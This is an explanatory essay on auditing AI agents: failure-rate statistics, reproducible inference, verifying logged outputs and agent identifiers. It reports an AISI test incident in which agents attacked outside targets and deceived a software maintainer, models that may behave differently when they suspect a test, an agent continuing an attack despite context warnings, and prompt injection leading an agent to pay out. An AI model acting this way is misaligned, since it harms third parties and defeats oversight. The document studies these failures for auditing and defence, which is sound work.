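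An agent's possible outputs are also finite in number, since its model has a fixed vocabulary and a limit on length. Even a complete list of them would be useless to an auditor, because whether an output does harm depends on what the text means and where it goes. An agent with few tools can still do a huge number of things. The support agent might have only four tools, but if one of them sends email, it accepts any message to anyone. A tool that runs commands accepts any program.

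Randomness over a known list of actions is manageable. If the retailer knows that its agent refunds, escalates, queries or denies, it can measure how often each occurs, estimate the cost of each mistake, and decide whether the total is acceptable. It cannot estimate the frequency or cost of behaviour that is missing from the list.

Statisticians can partly fill the gap with the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for species they have not yet found. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If reviewers read 1,000 runs and found six kinds of behaviour that each occurred once, the chance of something new in the next run would be about 0.6%. But the estimate doesn't indicate what the new behaviour would be, or whether it would cost the retailer a little or a lot.

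### The AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* says that seven models made a total of 122 runs. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools. To measure the most the models could do, it also ran them without the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous activity.

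In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test, aimed at real people and organisations. The most serious sequence was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to do so. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told not to deceive. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters.

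That is a fair criticism of the set-up, and it shows that foresight comes in degrees. Someone at AISI could have written "attacks something outside the test" on a list of possible failures. AISI itself says that it did not anticipate the extent or severity of what happened. An entry that broad is a good reason to restrict internet access, but it gives a reviewer little idea of what to search for in thousands of pages of transcripts. (How specific the law requires foresight to be is a separate question.)

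AISI discovered the behaviour through its general security monitoring, which on 28 July flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff looked at what the agent on that machine had been doing and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, so some of it had gone unnoticed for days. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. It counted the 19 actions only afterwards, by scanning and reading the transcripts of all the runs. An agent that did similar things over an ordinary connection might not have set off the alert.

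### Why 8.2% is nobody's failure rate

Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) were affected, but this does not establish that AI agents misbehave in about one run in twelve. The table combines AISI's counts with the number of affected runs for Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5, taken from the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
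|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The 8.2% figure is an average weighted by how many runs AISI gave each model, and no model in this table has that rate. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, about 25 would have been affected at Mythos 5's rate. If it had left out Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, there would have been no affected runs. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 runs would be a worse measure, because most of the actions belonged to one connected sequence.

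The 20.9% figure is an uncertain estimate of the true rate for Mythos 5. If the 43 runs had been independent repeats of the same test, a standard calculation would put the true rate anywhere from about 10% to 36%. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. The test also varied between runs. In some, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that there was no solution within the intended limits. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to go beyond those limits, though agents also did so in some runs where the instructions were correct.

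So the rate describes Mythos 5 without its usual filters and with open internet access, on two hard and sometimes faulty challenges. It can't be applied to a retailer's support agent.

### What a clean test record rules out

If all 122 runs had gone as intended, the result would put an upper limit on how often the agents misbehave, but it would not show that they never do.

Let *p* be the probability that a single run contains a failure. If runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs contain no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

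(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 122, this gives about 2.4%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would be less than 5% likely, so 2.4% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A retailer that handles 100,000 complaints a year could therefore test its agent on 122 of them, see no failures, and still face up to 2,400 failures a year.

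The same equation gives the number of runs needed to catch a rare behaviour. To have a 95% chance of seeing something at least once when it occurs in one run out of 1,000, a tester needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

or about 3,000 runs. For short refund cases this is affordable. It is much harder for long tasks. According to a timeline that Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report, the most serious sequence in the July incident lasted about 34.5 hours, and 3,000 runs of that length would take nearly 12 years if a tester did them one after another.

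The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises a failure when it happens. Open-endedness weakens this assumption more than the others, because people and automated checkers mostly look for failures they have thought of. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, a clean record over 122 runs is compatible with a failure rate of about 4.9%, double the original limit. Nobody knows what share of unlisted failures reviewers notice, so testers cannot make this correction with confidence.

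Anthropic's search of its own records illustrates the difficulty of finding such behaviour. In July 2026, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which turned out in August to contain a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used a first scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

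Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the agent presumably had no route to an outside system and so could not have failed this way. The search is better evidence that incidents can go unread in a company's records for months, even when the company is looking for them.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers usually report how often an agent succeeds, and two measures of success over repeated runs are easy to confuse. The first, pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^*k*, is the probability that all *k* succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

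pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a 73% chance of succeeding in all three. Over ten attempts, the chance of succeeding every time falls to 35%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the chance of at least one success as an upper bound on how an agent performs when it repeats a task, and the chance of succeeding every time as a lower bound.

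Which measure matters depends on whether someone can throw away the bad attempts. A programmer can ask a coding agent for five versions of a fix and keep one that passes the tests, so pass@5 is a reasonable measure. A retailer's agent gets one run per customer, and the retailer is answerable for every run, so it can't handle order A173 five times and keep the best refund.

Real attempts are not fully independent, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out, so *p*ᵏ is only a rough guide. If the payment service is slow all afternoon, every refund that afternoon is more likely to go wrong. Agents also pass some tasks reliably and others hardly ever, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in financial auditing. For this reason, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs from variation between tasks.

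Measurements from late 2026 suggest that better models are often, but not always, more consistent. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents tried to diagnose the cause of each software failure in three runs. Agents using Luna, the weaker of two models, had mixed results on 32% to 36% of cases, solving them in some runs but not others. With Sol, the stronger model, this share fell to 7% to 8%. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of Sol's improvement came from solving more consistently the cases that Luna could already solve some of the time.

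With the weaker model, OpenAI's Codex agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs, while a rival agent scored between 66% and 71%. A tester who ran each agent only once could have ranked either first. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too often base an agent's success rate on a single run and too rarely give the number of runs.

Repeating a test helps little when an agent fails in the same way each time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks that involve a series of decisions. In the "B-divert" group of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts, and the failures tended to recur from one attempt to the next. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, meaning it solved each task on all three attempts or on none. A repeated failure is in some ways easier for an auditor, because it leaves many similar records and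 can be studied by running the agent again.

A test that looks for particular wording in the agent's messages will constantly fail even when the agent behaves correctly. Yagubyan recommends checking the tool calls instead, and suggests that a monitor could compare just the first two calls of a live run with those of a reference run, since most differences start there. That would be an easy way to notice that the support agent had skipped the order lookup. But a reference run is another kind of list, so the monitor would flag a legitimate new approach as readily as a bad one. It would also miss an agent that started normally and did something strange on the fortieth call.

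### Last month's test may describe a different system

These calculations all assume that the agent in use is the same as the one tested. The retailer may test its support agent thoroughly in March, but by April the agent may behave differently under the same name.

Some of the change comes from use, as notes build up in the agent's memory. An agent can also pick up what others have left behind. Agents did this in AISI's test, where later runs began in an environment that earlier runs had altered, even though AISI had not changed the model or the task.

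A new tool can let an agent do more than its deployer expects, because the agent can combine it with the tools it already has. With only a refund tool and an order database, the support agent can't impersonate anyone to a courier. With an email account as well, it could do that, and it could also send one customer's order history to another. Tests run before the email account was added provide no evidence about whether the agent would do either.

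Behaviour can also change between versions of a model. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, each with an opportunity to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 went as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, a later version. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. A deployer that relied on old test results when changing versions could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how often the new version would attempt such an attack.

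Two models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, had a rate of zero, but probably for different reasons. The researchers read the models' written reasoning and found that Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. This suggests that GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

The zero for Opus 5.5 has a different weakness. Anthropic's newer models often noted in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether they respect the limits set for them. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, even a thousand clean test runs may be poor evidence of how it behaves in live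 use, however good the statistics are. The results for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89% of samples, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet.

AISI's judgement about open internet access went out of date as models improved. It had decided that the risk was acceptable with earlier generations of models, and it says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Open access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

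### Bounding behaviour without predicting it

A retailer can guard against much of this unspecified behaviour by restricting what its agent is able to do, without predicting everything the agent might do. The refund tool can reject any payment above £100 and any second refund on the same order. The email tool can send messages only to the address on the customer's account. With these rules in place, the retailer can be confident that the agent won't pay out £5,000 or write to the courier, whatever tokens the model draws. AISI (2026) applies this principle to its own tests, saying that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

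For this to work, ordinary software has to enforce the rule, because an instruction in the agent's context is only more text for the model to read. Järviniemi and colleagues showed that such an instruction can fail when they recreated the July incident with simulated tools. They edited the shortened context from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in most samples but continued in 3 of 25. That failure rate would be too high for a payment limit. However, limits on a task would normally appear in the deployer's or the user's instructions, and a model might follow them more reliably there than in a summary of earlier work.

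Enforced rules also depend on someone setting them up correctly. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its records, Claude was told during tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

Even correctly enforced rules apply only to what the software can check. A program can easily compare a refund with a £100 limit, but it can't easily decide whether an email is misleading or promises something the retailer never offers. Checking the recipient against the address on the customer's account doesn't help with that. Another language model could read each email before it goes out, but its judgement would also be probabilistic.

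Rules that apply to single actions can miss the combined effect of several actions. If the refund limit applies to each payment, an agent might settle a £300 claim with several smaller refunds on different orders, each within the limit. The retailer should probably add a limit per customer, but it has to think of the problem first. This again requires listing behaviours in advance, although the list of things to forbid may be shorter than the list of things an agent might do.

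Tight rules also make agents less useful. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could fetch the tools they needed. Companies often buy agents to handle cases that nobody wrote a procedure for, and an agent that can take only four approved actions will hand most of those cases to a human. This may be a good tradeoff for a refund agent. But a coding agent has to run programs to test them, and limiting it to a complete list of permitted commands would remove much of the reason for having it.

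AISI is combining the two approaches in response to the incident. It is building finer controls on which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and adding monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test during a run.

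## Whether a past run can be reproduced

Limits on payments and recipients narrow what an agent can do, but the retailer may still have to investigate a refund that every limit allowed. A common argument implies that it can't:

1. Auditing an action requires executing the process again and getting the same result.
2. Nobody can execute an AI agent again and count on the same result.
3. So nobody can audit an AI agent's actions.

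The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is false for most of what an auditor wants to know, although the second is true of most agents in use today, mainly because of how companies choose to run the models.

In some settings the first premise is reasonable. Several free-software projects practise "reproducible builds", in which anyone can compile the published source code and check that the result matches the distributed program bit for bit. A mismatch may mean someone tampered with the program. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) calls for a similar practice for AI models. Nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so Hatta argues that "the only available form of audit is procedural", meaning a check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs.

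Hatta is mainly concerned with how developers produce a model, and whether a certain file came from certain ingredients. The investigator of order A173 wants to know what happened on one occasion. A record of that run can help even if the run can't be reproduced, just as a film of a lottery draw can show whether all the balls were in the drum.

### Re-running and replay

Re-running means executing the agent again and letting it choose afresh. Replay means stepping through a past run while feeding its recorded choices and observations back in. Suppose the retailer kept the full contexts, outputs and tool results of the run that refunded order A173. A replay would go like this:

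1. The auditor's software loads the first context, which contains the agent's instructions, the refund policy and the complaint. It doesn't call the model. It takes the recorded output, a lookup of order A173, and parses it as the live software did.
2. It doesn't query the database either. It supplies the recorded result: the customer paid £40 twelve days earlier, the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel, and a note on the file asks staff to be generous because an earlier delivery was late.
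3. It adds this result to the context and takes the second recorded output, a call to refund £40. It supplies the payment service's recorded confirmation, so no money moves.
4. It takes the third output, a message to the customer, and the run ends.

The auditor can now see that the agent checked the return before paying, refunded the right amount and had the current policy in its context. From this, the auditor can decide whether the refund complied with the policy without running a model.

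Replay can also reveal a faulty record. The code that parses outputs and assembles contexts is ordinary software, so the auditor can rerun it if the retailer has kept the same version. If the context it assembles in step 3 differs from the logged one, part of the record is missing or wrong. But the method depends on a complete log that nobody has falsified. The auditor also can't read any part of the context that the supplier has encrypted, as OpenAI does when it shortens a context in Codex.

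### Would it have refunded without the note?

A replay shows that the note was in the context when the model wrote the refund call. It can't show whether the note made a difference, because the recorded outputs stay the same no matter what the auditor deletes from the context. To test that, the auditor needs new runs in which the model generates its outputs again.

The auditor could restart the agent many times from the point just after the lookup, including the note in half the runs and keeping everything else the same. Suppose the agent refunds the customer in 70 of 100 runs with the note and 20 of 100 without it. The note then raises the refund rate by about 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38 to 62.

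This still doesn't show whether the original refund depended on the note. Only 20 in 100 runs without the note end in a refund, so, leaving sampling error aside, at most 20 of the 70 refunds with the note would have happened without it. At least 50 of the 70, or 71%, therefore depended on the note. If the random draws in the two sets of runs are unrelated, the share is 80%. The auditor can report that the refund probably wouldn't have happened without the note, and can state how likely that is.

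A fixed seed would give a definite but somewhat arbitrary answer. Deleting the note changes the token probabilities, so the same random numbers can select different tokens, and another seed might give the opposite result. How often each result occurs over many seeds is more informative.

These experiments need simulated tools as well as a log, because with the real payment tool connected, the 200 runs would pay out 90 refunds. Hydari and Iqbal suggest using snapshots, recorded tool outputs and mock services. If a new run makes a query that the original never made, such as whether the customer has other open complaints, there is no recorded output to return. The auditor then needs a copy of the database from that day, or has to make up a plausible answer. The supplier must also still offer the same model. Järviniemi and colleagues worked this way when they edited the context from which Mythos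 5 resumed its attack and counted how often it continued.

If the log includes token probabilities, they give a first indication with less computation. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how much numerical noise would affect the text. An auditor could use them in a similar way to find points where the agent could easily have done something else. A refund call that began with a token at probability 0.55 would be one such point, while a call that began with a token at 0.999 was nearly certain given that context. But the probabilities apply only to the context that the model actually read, so they can't replace the runs without the note.

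### Making a model repeat itself

The second premise is weaker than it was a few years ago. Identical requests can produce different outputs even without random sampling, because the load on a server affects the order in which it adds numbers, but engineers now have several ways to prevent this.

Batch-invariant computation, the method Thinking Machines used to make its 1,000 completions identical, adds numbers in the same order whatever the load. This makes computation slower, because no single order is the fastest for every batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. A graphics processor with only one such sum to do can save time by splitting it between two of its units, but with four sums it can keep both units busy without splitting any of them.

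LMSYS reports that SGLang's deterministic mode has an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. Zhao and colleagues tested much larger models and report that batch-invariant computation can cut a server's throughput by up to 74%.

The reproducible mode also slows down customers who don't need it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got a total of 931 tokens per second in the ordinary mode. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible output, all of them had to use the slower calculations, and the total fell to 415 tokens per second.

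Their own system, LLM-42, lets the server generate text in the usual fast way and then checks it:

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it with other requests, so the first token is reproducible.
2. It drafts the next few dozen tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
3. A second pass through the same model recomputes the drafted tokens together, always in a block of the same size. Because the size is fixed, the order of the additions is too.
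4. The server keeps the drafted tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the second pass, and discards the rest of the draft. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the second pass, so that small differences don't carry over.
5. It releases the checked tokens and drafts the next block.

Suppose heavy load on a server changes which of two nearly tied options the draft takes, so the draft begins an escalation of order A173 while the second pass picks the lookup. The server discards the escalation before the agent's software receives it. Drafts may vary from run to run, but the released text always matches the second pass.

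When one of 11 requests had to be reproducible, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% fewer than in the ordinary mode. When every request had to be reproducible, the server recomputed at most 11% of tokens in the offline tests, and usually far fewer. Gond and colleagues measured speed on only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and their prototype briefly pauses all requests during each check.

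Other systems get repeatable arithmetic by controlling the shape of the batch. CoRun processes each prompt alone and then generates text in batches of a constant size, filling empty places with dummy entries. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes the layout only for the requests that need protection, and one version added less than 1% to the response time of ordinary batching. In the paper's tests, changing only the layout of the batch led the model to write a different tool call for 2 of 188 queries, or about 1%. At that rate, a retailer whose agent makes one call for each of 100,000 complaints a year would see roughly 1,000 different calls.

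A mode labelled "deterministic" may not be fully deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define deterministic inference as producing bit-for-bit identical scores whenever the model, configuration, prompt and initial sampler state are the same, however the server schedules the work. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving models. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. On Gemma3-4B, all four produced some mismatches in every category of test. Different scores often lead to the same token, so a mismatch does not necessarily change the output. Their own system, also called Vosti, comes with a computer-checked proof and produced matching scores in all 5,488 comparisons, but it was slower than the ordinary modes of both programs.

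Hatta calls bit-exact reproduction "a tractable engineering problem", and these results support that for the model's part of a run. Tool results are harder to reproduce, because server settings can't restore last month's order database. To reproduce the whole run, an auditor has to feed in the recorded tool results, as in a replay, and rerun only the model.

### What exact reproduction requires

The table lists what someone must keep to make the model produce the same tokens again. The last column assumes that the retailer buys access to the model from another company and cooperates with the auditor.

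| What to keep | What it determines | Can an outside auditor get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and version | The scores for any given context | Usually only a name or version label; the supplier keeps the weights |
| Full context | What the model read | Mostly, from the retailer's log, but not text that the supplier added or encrypted |
| Decoder settings | How scores become probabilities | The settings the retailer chose, but perhaps not the supplier's defaults |
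| Random-number state | Which tokens the decoder draws | Only a seed, if the service accepts one |
| Numerical environment: processor type and number, software versions, number format, batch layout | How the scores are rounded | Generally no |
| Tool results | What the model read after each action | Yes, if the retailer or the tool provider kept them |

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint" alongside its seed, to help customers notice changes in the systems behind the service. A fingerprint can show an auditor that the set-up has changed since the refund, but it doesn't restore the old set-up.

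A retailer that runs a downloadable model on its own servers can keep everything in the table, but it also has to preserve the equipment. Zhao and colleagues state that CoRun's guarantee doesn't cover different hardware, software versions or number formats, or splitting the model across a different number of processors. A retailer that replaces its processors every few years could lose the ability to reproduce older runs exactly.

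If the conditions do match, the auditor can pick a segment of a long log and regenerate only that. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) bases this method on the fact that a model given the prompt and the first part of its own output will continue with the same remaining tokens.

### Checking a logged output against a model

An auditor who can't match the numerical environment can still test whether a logged output plausibly came from the stated model. This matters because services don't always run a model as advertised. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies serving the model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in their tool-calling behaviour. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and caused Claude to insert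 Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

Their main method needs a trusted copy of the model and the seed from the original run. The auditor feeds the copy the prompt and the logged output together. A single pass gives the copy's scores at every position, which is faster than generating the text again. The auditor can then use these scores and the random numbers from the seed to work out which token the copy would have chosen at each position.

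The method is built around a common way of sampling, which adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. Write ℓ for the copy's scores, *g* for the random numbers and *T* for the temperature. If the copy picks token *a* and the log contains token *b*, the discrepancy is

*δ* = (ℓₐ + *T*·*g*ₐ) − (ℓ_b + *T*·*g*_b)

In the earlier toy case, the lookup scored 2.5 and the escalation 1.35. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives random numbers of 0.2 for the lookup and 1.9 for the escalation, with lower totals for the other tokens. The lookup then totals 2.7 and the escalation 3.25, so the copy escalates. If the log also shows an escalation, *δ* is 0. If it shows a lookup, *δ* is 0.55. Qi and colleagues found that a numerical difference of 0.125 in one score reversed the order of two competing tokens, so a *δ* of 0.01 could easily be noise, while 0.55 would deserve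 a closer look.

Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the auditor's copy. To judge the rest, the auditor averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the result with the range from set-ups known to be honest. Within 300 tokens, this comparison almost perfectly distinguished the proper model from one whose parameters had been compressed to 4 bits to save money. Subtler changes took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A refund call is perhaps 30 tokens long, so the method is better for checking that a service runs the stated model than for authenticating one line of a log.

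Without the seed, the auditor can measure how probable the logged tokens were under the copy of the model. Detecting some faults, including compression, then takes about five to ten times as much text as it does with the seed. This method is also easier to cheat, because a provider using a compressed model could adjust the temperature until the average probability looked right. In the experiments, this reduced detection to near chance.

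The provider can also save small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as it runs. These can reveal 4-bit compression within two tokens, but they show only that the text and the calculations are consistent with each other. A dishonest provider could write any text it liked, pass it through the real model and save valid fingerprints.

All these checks require the model's weights, which the supplier of a closed model won't normally hand over. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the supplier prove mathematically, for selected requests, how far its computation departed from the claimed model. The proof allows for ordinary rounding noise, but the supplier has to agree to produce it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) investigates a check that doesn't need the supplier's agreement. The auditor repeatedly asks the service trivial questions with one-token answers and compares the distribution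 of answers with the known pattern for the stated model. This tests only the current service, so it provides little evidence of which model handled order A173 a month ago.

### The case against enforced determinism

Speed is one reason not to make every agent reproducible. More fundamentally, Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model represents a range of possible outputs, and that reducing it to one output per prompt hides most of its behaviour. They report that models that look reliable on a single deterministic run often fail when the prompt is reworded, and that rare dangerous outputs appear only when testers sample many times.

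In the toy case, the support agent always looks up the order at temperature zero, so a test would never reveal that the model gives a 2% probability to denying the request. If the retailer then used sampling in live service, the agent would deny some customers' requests. Using temperature zero in live service too would prevent this for that exact complaint, but a slightly different wording might make denial the most likely action, which the test would not have revealed.

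This is a good argument against testing an agent on a single output, but a much weaker one against reproducibility, because a reproducible system doesn't have to use temperature zero. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a separate seed for each request, so a tester can use 100 seeds to draw 100 outputs from the model's full range, and later repeat any of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept that bit-for-bit determinism is valuable for debugging and some audits, but their general aim is for the frequencies of different outputs to stay stable across runs and machines. The experiment with the note also relies on this stability, since 70 refunds in 100 runs would mean little if the same test produced 40 next week.

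Operators can therefore reserve determinism for diagnosis and leave ordinary traffic alone. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and LLM-42 lets a customer request determinism for individual calls. However, someone has to turn it on before the run. If order A173 went through in the ordinary mode, a later deterministic run will give a repeatable result, but not necessarily the original one. A retailer could request reproducible outputs for large refunds, where a dispute is more likely to make this worthwhile. For the rest, it can store the text the model wrote, which requires no special mode and is all a replay needs from the model.

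## What an agent identifier identifies

The investigator has to find the run that refunded order A173 before replaying it. The retailer may have stored thousands of runs from the same day, and the payment company's record of the refund may name only the retailer. If the agent had sent a unique identifier with its refund request, and both companies had kept it, the investigator could match the refund to the run.

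The identifier could refer to the model, the retailer's support agent as a whole, the copy that dealt with this customer, or the manager who allowed the agent to issue refunds. Each would lead the investigator to different evidence and people.

### An identifier and its attributes

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an identifier should refer to an instance, which it defines roughly as one user and one history of interaction. A customer's chat about order A173 would be one instance and the next customer's chat another, even if both used the same model on the same machine. Two instances of one system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, or because an attacker has taken control of one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares instances to the running copies of a program, which the operating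 system distinguishes by process ID.

In the 2024 proposal, an ID contains a unique string, called the identifier, and a set of attributes, meaning any information about the instance that might be useful to someone dealing with it. The suggested identifier is a system identifier and an instance identifier joined by a colon. The support agent's might be `support-v7:4f19c2`, where `support-v7` is the same for every chat that runs on version 7 and `4f19c2` is unique to this chat.

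The attributes for order A173 could include the deployer's name, the system version, permission to refund up to £100, a list of past incidents and the ID of the agent that started this one. An ID can contain this information or link to it, and different parties can see different amounts. For example, the payment company might see the refund limit, but only an authority with a legal right to the customer's identity could see it. For a first trial, Chan and colleagues suggest three attributes: a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of the system's incidents, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants.

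The closest familiar parallel is an aircraft's tail number, which refers to one particular aircraft. A regulator can use it to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incidents, as well as records that cover every aircraft of the type. But an airliner flies for decades, and nobody can duplicate it. A support chat may last five minutes and usually ends before it has any history worth looking up, so most of the useful history belongs to the system.

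A user account is a coarser identifier, because it separates one user's activity from another's but doesn't distinguish between agents that work for the same user. If the retailer has a single account with the payment company, the company can't tell the retailer's instances apart from the account alone.

An API key, a secret string that a program sends to a service to gain access, usually identifies a customer or a device, and only at that service. The courier does not recognize the key that the support agent uses at the payment company. If one instance of the agent caused trouble at both companies, they would have no shared identifier for it.

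### When another party can rely on an ID

Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before the payment company can trust the contents of an ID attached to a refund request. The table shows the first three, each of which guards against a particular attack.

| Condition | Attack | What an attacker might do | Existing defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ID is the same as the one its author created | Tampering | Change the refund limit from £100 to £1,000 on the way | An encrypted connection, as for websites |
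| The claimed author really wrote it | ID spoofing | Write a false ID and claim that the retailer issued it | A digital signature |
| The ID belongs to this instance | Instance spoofing | Copy a genuine ID and attach it to another agent | A cryptographic link between the ID and the instance's outputs |

The fourth condition is that the payment company trusts the author, and cryptography doesn't help with that. The retailer could sign an ID stating that a human approves every refund when nobody does. Honest authors also make mistakes. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, so an ID that linked to the card would have described an older system.

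All four conditions can hold while someone else controls the agent. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as the complaint. If the support agent follows them and pays out, its ID is still unaltered, correctly signed, attached to the right instance and from a trusted author. The ID correctly shows which agent made the payment, but the investigator needs the contents of the run to find the planted text.

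### Which changes make a new agent

Chan and colleagues define an instance by cause and effect. An instance's record includes what happened earlier in the conversation, because that can influence what the agent does next, but not strangers' conversations, which normally can't. Instances that share a processor may still affect each other slightly, as when a busier server changes how a model's scores are rounded, but it would make little sense to merge two customers' IDs for that reason.

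If the customer dislikes the agent's reply and presses a button to get another, the proposal treats each reply as the start of a separate branch, with its own ID and a link to the conversation they share. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because regenerating a reply doesn't reverse a payment. If both branches refunded £40, the second may have had no record of the first refund in its context. To the investigator, the agent would appear to have knowingly paid twice if the branches shared one ID, and the refunds might look like the work of unrelated agents if the branches had separate IDs with no link between them.

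When an agent is copied for another user, the copy also needs a new ID that links to the original's. If the copy keeps the old ID, an investigator can't tell which of the two agents issued a refund. If the new ID has no link, a fault that the copies inherited is hard to spot. Ten copies of an agent with a planted instruction in its context could issue ten improper refunds that look like separate mistakes.

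A sub-agent, which another agent starts to do part of its task, should have its own ID linked to its parent's. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent makes scam phone calls through many sub-agents, some of them run by different deployers. The telephone company records the ID behind each call, and the links lead the police back to the first agent and its user. Without the links, each deployer would hold one small piece of the case. If the sub-agents all used the parent's ID, the police could still find the user, but the ID wouldn't show which deployer's system had made a given call. (Working out which of several agents caused a bad outcome is a separate and harder problem.)

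Two agents that share a memory file should keep separate IDs, even though each can influence the other through the file. Suppose one agent writes in the file that the warehouse scanner is broken and that all parcels count as returned, and the next day the other refunds order A173 because of this note. If both agents had the same ID, an investigator couldn't tell which one wrote the note. Separate IDs solve this only if each note includes its writer's ID, because otherwise the second agent seems to have made the claim up.

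Chan and colleagues say that a system should get a new system identifier when its underlying model is replaced. A conversation that is still open could keep its instance identifier, so that its history stays in one piece. Suppose the old model makes improper refunds in 1% of cases and the new one in 3%, and each handles 5,000 complaints in the same month. If the system identifier stays the same, the investigator finds 200 improper refunds in 10,000 cases, a rate of 2% that neither model had. The retailer can only change the system identifier if the supplier tells it about the new model.

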